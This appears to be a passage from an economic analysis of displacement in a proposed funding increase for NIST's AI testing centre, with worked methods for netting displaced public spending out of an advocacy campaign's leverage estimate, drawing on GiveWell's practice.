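Most flypaper estimates imply displacement of 30 to 70 per cent, with a median of about 55 per cent. The rate for CAISI should be lower, because a minimum of $27 million for the whole centre would stop NIST from withdrawing the $11 million it already spends there. The $16 million increase can displace only the growth that NIST would have paid for anyway. That growth is about 20 per cent of the increase if NIST would have raised its spending to the judged baseline of $14 million, and half if it would have raised it to $19 million.

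This estimate depends on the wording of the law. If Congress reserved $16.1 million for new testing and set no minimum for the centre as a whole, NIST could move the existing $11 million elsewhere, and displacement could reach 69 per cent. If Congress only repeated the "up to" wording that Federal Budget IQ quotes from the 2026 explanatory statement, NIST would not have to spend any of the increase on CAISI.

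**All AI work at NIST.** Without the increase, NIST would probably have taken some of the extra money for CAISI from its other AI research. With the increase, that research keeps its money, so the AI line as a whole gains more than CAISI does. The central rate is based on the judgement that about half of that extra money would have come from other AI research.

For **all NIST laboratory work**, the estimate depends on whether the laboratory total rose to make room for CAISI. The 2026 pattern and the House bill both suggest that it mostly did not. The White House's interest in AI is a reason to think it rose a little, and the 75 per cent estimate reflects a judgement that it rose by a quarter of the increase. On the central figures, NIST's AI work gains $14.4 million, the laboratory total rises by $4 million and other laboratory lines lose about $10 million, which is only 7 per cent of the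 cuts proposed for them.

The bill's final total is unlikely to rise much because of $16.1 million, so full displacement is the best estimate both for the whole bill and for public spending as a whole. The low estimate of 90 per cent allows for the chance that negotiators raise the total partly to pay for AI.

**AI safety work inside and outside government.** This estimate combines growth that NIST would have funded anyway with work that other employers lose when people move to the centre. NIST's breakdown assigns about half of the increase to staff and research contracts. If *k* is the share of that half which draws people from safety work that nobody then replaces, the displacement rate is

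1 − (1 − *d*) × (1 − *k*/2),

where *d* is the rate for CAISI. In the central case *d* is 20 per cent and *k* is judged to be 30 per cent, giving 32 per cent, which the table rounds to 30. The low and high cases use 10 and 60 per cent for *k*. Information about where CAISI's recent recruits came from would narrow this range considerably.

The first-year rate for CAISI should not be applied unchanged to later years, because districts that received school grants had offset them completely after three years, and Congress may drop the minimum from later bills. A central rate of 35 per cent for the third year is a reasonable judgement if the centre still has strong supporters in Congress.

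### Checks after one and three years

An analyst should record the estimate and the reasons for it before seeing the results. NIST's budget requests include actual commitments from two fiscal years earlier, so the figures for fiscal 2027 should appear in the fiscal 2029 request, early in 2028.

The first thing to check is how much money NIST obligates. If that is the same share of its AI appropriation as in 2025, it would be $54.7 million of the $73.0 million requested for 2027, less than the $70.0 million NIST planned for 2026. Unspent money should not be counted as displacement, though it has not paid for any testing. Congress may also respond to a large unspent balance by appropriating less the following year.

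Hiring is the most likely cause of delay. NIST plans 34 new posts, 29 of them technical, but has budgeted for the equivalent of 25 full-time staff in the first year because it expects some posts to be vacant. FedScoop reported that Michael Kratsios hopes to get around the pay gap by recruiting experts for temporary "tours of duty". If NIST fills far fewer posts than planned, both the gain in testing and the loss to other employers will be smaller than estimated.

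The analyst should also look for people and projects that NIST has relabelled as AI work. The request removes no posts from other laboratory lines, so if AI gains 34 posts while those lines lose a similar number, some of the new staff have probably moved from elsewhere in NIST. Comparing lists of projects and their lead scientists from before and after the increase would show whether old work continued under a new name. A transfer alone does not prove relabelling, because the scientist may have started testing AI models.

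After three years, the main concern is that NIST may have gradually cut its other AI research while CAISI kept its full $27 million. At 1.7 per cent inflation, the $45.9 million that the request leaves for that research would need to grow to about $47.5 million by fiscal 2029 to keep its value. If NIST spent only $39.5 million on it, the $8 million shortfall would equal about half of the original increase. The analyst would then check whether cybersecurity and the other laboratory lines had shrunk by a similar proportion. If they had, a general cut would be a better explanation than displacement by CAISI.

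Refused requests are also worth following up. GiveWell has sometimes checked how many of the programmes it declined to fund went ahead anyway. If Congress refuses the CAISI increase and gives no other instruction, what NIST then spends on the centre will be direct evidence of the baseline. Spending close to $11 million would suggest the $14 million estimate was too high, while $19 million would mean NIST was willing to pay for half of the increase itself.

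## Netting displaced spending out of a leverage estimate

A campaign that moves $8 of public money for every dollar it spends has a gross leverage of 8. Whether a donor should pay for the campaign also depends on the good that the $8 and the donor's dollar would have done elsewhere. An analyst who knows roughly where the public money came from can make that comparison by putting a value on each use.

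### The calculation

All the values need the same unit. A convenient one is the good done by a dollar given directly to the donor's best alternative, perhaps an independent group that tests AI models. A public dollar worth 0.5 then does half as much good as a dollar given to that group.

Call the value of the earmarked use *V*. Suppose that a share *s*₁ of the earmarked money comes from a source that would otherwise have funded something worth *v*₁ per dollar, a share *s*₂ from a source that would have funded something worth *v*₂, and so on until the shares add up to one. Then

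net value per earmarked dollar = *V* − (*s*₁*v*₁ + *s*₂*v*₂ + …)

net leverage = gross leverage × net value per earmarked dollar.

Gross leverage has to be an expected value because campaigns often fail. Suppose a campaign costs $500,000 and raises the chance of a $20 million earmark from 30 to 50 per cent. On average it moves $4 million, or $8 per dollar spent.

Suppose the earmarked use is worth 0.5 per dollar, and that 10 per cent of the money would have gone to that use anyway, 50 per cent comes from other research worth 0.2, and 40 per cent comes from other public spending worth 0.1. Without the earmark, each dollar would have been worth 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.04 = 0.19, so the net value of earmarking it is 0.31. With gross leverage of 8, net leverage is 8 × 0.31, or about 2.5. A dollar given to this campaign would therefore do about 2.5 times as much good as a dollar given to the donor's best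 alternative.

What the government would have done anyway can enter this calculation in two places. The 30 per cent chance that the earmark passes without the campaign belongs in gross leverage, and the 10 per cent that the agency would have spent on the purpose without the earmark belongs in the shares. An analyst who lowers both gross leverage and the shares for the same reason double-counts it.

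If net leverage is below 1, the donor should fund the alternative. If it is below zero, the campaign does harm even if it costs nothing. Each row of the table changes only one input.

| Change to the example | Net value per earmarked dollar | Net leverage |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0.31 | 2.5 |
| Gross leverage is 3 | 0.31 | 0.9 |
| 70% of the money would have gone there anyway | 0.10 | 0.8 |
| Displaced research is worth 0.6 | 0.11 | 0.9 |
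| Displaced research is worth 0.9 | −0.04 | −0.3 |
| Earmarked use is worth 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.7 |
| Earmarked use is worth 0.1 | −0.05 | −0.4 |

Net leverage falls below 1 once the earmarked use is worth less than 0.29, and below zero once it is worth less than 0.16. Raising gross leverage cannot change the sign of net leverage. If an earmark has a net value of −0.05, a campaign for it with a gross leverage of 80 does ten times as much harm as one with a gross leverage of 8.

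For money that lasts several years, the analyst should net each year separately, because displacement can grow over time. If the campaign moves $4 in the first year and $4 in the third, and 40 per cent of the third-year money would have gone to the purpose anyway, net leverage falls from 2.5 to 2.1.

### What the advocacy dollar could have done instead

Campaign staff may cost more than their salaries if they could have done other valuable work. Flynn-Do (2022) allows for this in *Giving Multipliers*, a report for the donor adviser Founders Pledge on organisations that raise money for charities. In the report's invented example, one such organisation raises $10 for each dollar it spends. Some of the money goes to weaker charities, so Flynn-Do multiplies the $10 by a quality factor of 0.57. Seven of the ten staff also give up work worth about twice their salaries, so Flynn-Do multiplies again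 by a labour factor of 1/(1 + 0.7 × 2), or 0.42, which leaves about $2.40 for each dollar spent.

The same labour factor would cut the AI campaign's net leverage from 2.5 to 1.03, barely better than the donor's alternative. Flynn-Do is very unsure of the figure for forgone work and warns that the final estimates could be wrong by a factor of two or three.

In the fundraising model, Flynn-Do assumes that the money raised would otherwise have done almost no good. That assumption may be reasonable for the spare income of well-off people. Applying it to the AI campaign would value the displaced research and other spending at zero and raise net leverage to 3.6.

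The unit changes when the donor's options do. GiveWell measures programmes against a benchmark close to the value of giving cash to very poor people. In 2024 it generally required grants to do at least ten times as much good as the benchmark, and since May 2026 it has required six. A public programme worth three times the benchmark was worth 0.3 of a marginal GiveWell grant in 2024, and the same programme is worth 0.5 now. Coefficient Giving has halved its bar for global health and wellbeing grants. Measured in marginal grants, halving the bar doubles the value of the earmarked use and of everything it displaced, so a net leverage of 2.5 becomes 5 and a negative result stays negative.

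Mixing values from two funders adds a smaller error. Coefficient Giving's estimates of the cost-effectiveness of GiveWell's grants are, on average, 11 per cent higher than GiveWell's own.

### Displaced dollars and displaced value

The invented campaign's whole gain comes from shifting money from public uses worth 0.1 and 0.2 to one worth 0.5. Every dollar would have gone to some public use anyway, so displacement across all public spending is 100 per cent, and subtracting displaced dollars would wrongly give a gain of zero. Subtracting only the dollars displaced within the programme overstates the gain. Displacement at that level is just 10 per cent, so the result is 3.6 again.

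When money moves more than once, listing every change in spending is easier than assigning shares to sources. The first section's $15 million earmark, which a charity spent $300,000 to win, is an example. The changes are listed below, with invented values per dollar.

| Use | Change, $ million | Value per dollar | Change in value, million |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI testing in the agency | +5 | 0.5 | +2.50 |
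| Other AI safety research in the agency | +4 | 0.4 | +1.60 |
| Battery research | +6 | 0.2 | +1.20 |
| The other department | −15 | 0.1 | −1.50 |
| The foundation's AI testing | −3 | 0.5 | −1.50 |
| The museum | +3 | 0.05 | +0.15 |
| Total | 0 | | +2.45 |

Although the dollars sum to zero, the net value is 2.45 million. Dividing that by the $300,000 gives a net leverage of about 8, compared with a gross figure of 50. If the foundation had moved its $3 million to another AI safety project worth 0.5 instead of to the museum, net leverage would have been almost 13.

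### The cost of wholly new money

An earmark paid for with emergency money or a higher spending total does not displace other programmes, but it still costs taxpayers more than a dollar for each dollar collected, because taxes discourage work and encourage people to shelter income.

By convention, economists multiply public spending by 1.3, or by 1.5 to be more cautious, to allow for the cost of raising the money. Finkelstein and Hendren (2020), in *Welfare Analysis Meets Causal Inference*, call this multiplier a "smudge factor" and argue that no single figure can be right, because the cost depends on who pays. They cite estimates for the 1993 American tax increase on top earners, who responded by reporting less taxable income. That response lost the government 46 cents of every dollar the increase would otherwise have raised, so each dollar collected cost those taxpayers about $1.85. Raising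 a dollar by cutting a wage subsidy for low-income workers would cost those workers only about $1.10, though they are less able to afford it.

The donor still has to convert these costs into their own unit. Suppose the donor thinks that a dollar for the best alternative does 20 times as much good as a dollar left with a taxpayer, which makes the taxpayer's dollar worth 0.05. Collecting a dollar then costs 0.065 with the conventional factor and 0.093 at the 1993 rate. If the earmark were all new money, its net value would be 0.44 or 0.41 and net leverage would be 3.5 or 3.3, so the choice of factor hardly matters to this donor.

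How the donor values private spending matters far more. Someone who thinks a taxpayer's dollar is worth 0.4 would put the cost at 0.52, and the earmark would do harm. Few charitable donors would value a taxpayer's dollar that highly. GiveWell's bar is six times the value of raising the consumption of people who live on about $2.15 a day, and a dollar does much less for an average American than for them.

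Where a ceiling holds, taxes do not rise, and the cost of the earmark is the value of the programmes that are cut. More generally, Finkelstein and Hendren recommend comparing a spending increase with a specific way of paying for it, whether a cut elsewhere, a tax or a deficit. An analyst who subtracts the value of the programmes that were cut and also multiplies the earmark's full cost by 1.3 counts the same cost twice. If a quarter of an earmark is new money, the factor applies only to that quarter.

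### How GiveWell makes the adjustment

In 2018, GiveWell explained its method with a hypothetical charity that buys $5,000 of magic pills. The purchase causes a government to spend another $5,000 to distribute them, and the pills save 1,000 lives. Without the charity, the government would have spent its $5,000 on something that saved 250 lives.

In 2011, GiveWell would have added the two budgets together and gotten $10 per life saved. From 2014 to 2016, it would have counted the government's money at half its face value, because the government's alternative was half as effective, and gotten $7.50. Since late 2017, it has used the netting formula with lives as the unit. It counts only the charity's $5,000 as a cost and subtracts the 250 lives the government's alternative would have saved, which gives $6.67. A fundraiser who left out the government's alternative would claim $5.

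The change made the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, which treats parasitic worms, look twice as cost-effective as it did when GiveWell counted everyone's costs equally. Governments and drug companies paid about 60 per cent of its programmes' costs, and GiveWell thought most of those resources would otherwise have done less good. The Against Malaria Foundation looked about 20 per cent worse, because other funders would have paid for some of its bed nets.

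GiveWell's *Seasonal Malaria Chemoprevention* (2024) applies the method to a programme that gives young children preventive malaria drugs in Burkina Faso. Before the adjustment, each $1 million that the charity Malaria Consortium spends there produces about 105,000 units of value, where one unit is the value of doubling one person's consumption for a year. GiveWell guessed that there was a 50 per cent chance that one or both of two large malaria funders, the Global Fund and the US President's Malaria Initiative, would have paid for the programme without the grant. In that case, the grant's effect is whatever those funders do with the money they save, which GiveWell values at about 15,000 units, or 90,000 fewer. A 50 per cent chance of losing 90,000 units lowers the estimate by 45,000, or 43 per cent. If GiveWell had given no value to the money those funders saved, it would have cut the estimate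 by 50 per cent.

The programme also uses about $118,000 of staff time and other support from the government of Burkina Faso. GiveWell thinks the government would otherwise have used this on programmes about a twentieth as valuable, so it counts a loss of about 600 units. It halves this loss too, because the programme might have gone ahead without the grant, and deducts 0.3 per cent.

GiveWell's range for the larger deduction is 23 to 64 per cent, which leaves the programme between 11 and 24 times as good as cash. For a less cost-effective programme, displacement alone could reverse the decision. In GiveWell's *Malaria Consortium — SMC in Karamoja, Uganda in 2024 and Nampula, Mozambique*, the deduction was 19 per cent and the final estimate was ten times cash. A deduction of 42 per cent, the pessimistic end of the range, lowers that estimate to seven times cash, below the minimum of eight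 that GiveWell cited for its top charities in 2024.

GiveWell sometimes has direct evidence of displacement. It has seen national malaria programmes reduce their applications to the Global Fund by the amount they expected from Malaria Consortium. In other cases it knows that displacement may occur but not whether it matters. After the American aid cuts of 2025, it paid for malaria campaigns that governments might have funded themselves (*Short-Term SMC Campaign Gaps in Guinea, Mali, Cameroon, Côte d'Ivoire, Togo*, 2025). It guessed that governments would have put treatment ahead of prevention, and it had no strong view on which was the better use of the money. If the two are equally good, a government loses nothing by switching from one to the other.

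### What does not carry over to AI safety

The same arithmetic applies to AI safety, but the evidence is weaker than GiveWell's. Trials found that the malaria drugs cut cases by about 75 per cent while children were taking them. Nobody has a comparable figure for a test of an AI model. The test's value depends on whether a company then fixes the model or a government restricts it, and a test that gives false reassurance could do harm.

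GiveWell's estimate is also much less sensitive than the hypothetical AI campaign's to errors in valuing what the government would otherwise have funded. In Burkina Faso, the government adds 12 cents to each dollar the charity spends, so doubling the value assigned to what the government gave up would raise the deduction from 0.3 to 0.6 per cent. The AI campaign moves $8 for each dollar spent, so doubling the value assigned to the displaced research and other spending would cut its net leverage from 2.5 to 1.4.

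An error of that size is easy to make. In 2018, GiveWell's best guess was that the government money its charities attracted would otherwise have done about 75 per cent as much good as GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor people. By 2024, its figure for Burkina Faso's government was about 1.5 times the value it assigned to cash. GiveWell used different methods and looked at different countries, so the two guesses aren't strictly comparable, but one is twice the other. GiveWell has since concluded that GiveDirectly's main programme is three to four times as good as it had thought, and in November 2025 it stopped using GiveDirectly as the benchmark. An analyst who borrows a figure such as "75 per cent as good as cash" needs to know which estimate of cash it referred to.

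GiveWell also deals with a few large funders whose habits it can study over many grants. It estimated the value of the Global Fund's alternative spending from data on how the Fund reallocated spare money between 2017 and 2019. An analyst could do the same for NIST by looking at which programmes it has moved money to in past years. The subcommittee that writes the bill leaves no such record, because it decides on everything at once.

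In an earlier post, GiveWell warned donors not to take charities' leverage figures at face value. It also noted that governments and other large funders often have better options for their money than small donors do, which is a good reason not to assume by default that displaced public spending has no value.

### Private responses and higher pay

An analyst can allow for higher pay and for staff drawn from other employers in either of two ways, but should not use both.

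In the earlier example of a field with 500 researchers, an extra $10 million would pay for 50 more people at the old salary, but public programmes gain 41, companies lose 11 and the field grows by only 30. One way to account for this is to reduce the value of the earmarked use from 0.5 to 0.3 per dollar, since the money adds 30 researchers instead of 50. The other is to credit the public programmes with 41 researchers, worth 0.41 per dollar, and subtract the 11 whom the companies lost, worth 0.11 if their work was equally good, which also gives 0.3.

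Scaling the value down to 0.3 and then subtracting the 11 lost researchers, which gives 0.19, counts their departure twice. In the campaign example, the same mistake would reduce net leverage from 1.0 to about 0.25.

The extra pay still has some value because it goes to the researchers. But valued at 0.05 per dollar, the 38 cents of each public dollar that goes to higher pay would add only about 0.02 to the net value.

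The previous section's displacement rate of about 30 per cent, for AI safety work inside and outside government, already includes these staff losses. An analyst who starts from that rate would count them twice by subtracting them separately.

### What the displaced research was worth

The previous section's central estimates for the CAISI increase can now go into the calculation. The values per dollar are illustrative.

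| Use | Change per earmarked dollar | Value per dollar | Change in value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Testing at CAISI | +$0.80 | 0.5 | +0.400 |
| Other AI research at NIST | +$0.10 | 0.3 | +0.030 |
| Other NIST laboratory work | −$0.65 | 0.2 | −0.130 |
| The rest of the bill | −$0.25 | 0.1 | −0.025 |
| Safety work at other employers | −$0.12 | 0.5 | −0.060 |
| Net value | | | +0.215 |

A campaign for this increase would need a gross leverage of at least 4.7 to beat the donor's best alternative. The result depends heavily on the value of 0.2 given to other laboratory work. If that work were worth more than 0.53, slightly more than the value of the testing itself, the increase would do harm.

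Some people would say that the NIST laboratory work displaced by the CAISI increase is valuable too. Manufacturers, hospitals and other laboratories rely on NIST's core metrology, and few other organisations would fund it if NIST stopped. AI testing is also a kind of measurement, so cutting NIST's expert statisticians could make the tests worse. DSIT's figure of £8 in net benefits per public pound gives this view some support. If a pound left with a taxpayer is worth 0.05, those benefits are worth 0.4. Valuing NIST's other laboratory work at 0.4 per pound would cut the net value of the CAISI increase to 0.085, and a campaign would then need a gross leverage of about 12.

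DSIT's figure is an average, but a small cut usually falls on work that is less valuable than average. GiveWell (2021) gives the example of a charity that can spend $1 million on bed nets where malaria is worst, at $5,000 per life saved, and another $2 million elsewhere, at $8,000. The average is about $6,700 per life saved, but a small cut would come out of the spending at $8,000. NIST would probably also protect its most important standards, as it protects laboratory posts in its 2027 request.

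This argument is weaker than in a normal year. The CAISI increase would come on top of cuts nine times its size, and NIST may already have dropped its least valuable projects to make those cuts. The next $10 million could then come from work it badly wants to keep.

Part of the disagreement is about how soon the work pays off, which better budget data won't resolve. If dangerous models are likely within a few years, a test next year is worth more than a better clock in 2040. Someone who expects AI to develop slowly would see little harm in testing later and more in breaking up a research group that took 20 years to build.

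The 0.1 for the rest of the bill also includes an unstated judgement about how to weigh losses to different people. Liscow and Sunstein point out in *Efficiency vs. Welfare in Benefit–Cost Analysis* that agencies with fixed budgets shift money directly from some people to others, and that a given sum matters more to poor people than to rich ones. A $50 million loss to poor people can therefore outweigh a $100 million gain to rich people. For decades, the White House's guidance on federal grants ignored this because it assumed the winners could compensate the losers, though they never did. A 2023 revision allowed agencies to give more weight to benefits for people with less money. By that standard, an earmark that displaces legal aid for people on low incomes does more harm than one that displaces the same amount of spending on office renovation.

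Finkelstein and Hendren say that economists have no special authority to decide such trade-offs but can state them clearly. For CAISI, that means publishing the break-even value of 0.53 next to the estimate, so that readers who value measurement science more highly can see whether to reject the conclusion.

### When the uncertain inputs move together

GiveWell's published ranges change one input at a time. That understates the uncertainty when a single mistake could make several inputs wrong at once.

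The three inputs for the invented campaign keep the same averages as before if the earmarked use is equally likely to be worth 0.3 or 0.7, the displaced research 0.05 or 0.35, and gross leverage is equally likely to be 4 or 12. If the inputs are independent, there are eight equally likely results, ranging from 0.2 to 6.8, with an average of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 2.1.

But the inputs may well share a cause. If dangerous AI is close, testing is worth more, slow research is worth less, and frightening incidents make legislators easier to persuade. If it is far off, all three effects reverse. In the extreme case, where the inputs always move together, only the best and worst results are possible, and they are equally likely. The standard deviation rises to 3.3, and the chance that the campaign does worse than the donor's alternative rises from three in eight to one in two.

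The average rises too, from 2.5 to 3.5, because the campaign moves the most money when the money is most useful. This higher average is valid only if gross leverage and net value actually rise together. An advocate who overrates both the threat from AI and their own influence on Congress will produce the same pattern in their estimates through bias.

The earmarks that are easiest to win may instead be the least useful, because legislators may find it easier to vote for a building or a prominent new office than for obscure tests. Suppose that gross leverage is 12 when the earmarked use is worth 0.3 and 4 when it is worth 0.7, and that the displaced research is always worth 0.2. Average net leverage is then 1.8. An analyst who multiplied the averages together would still report 2.5, because each input has the same average as in the original example.
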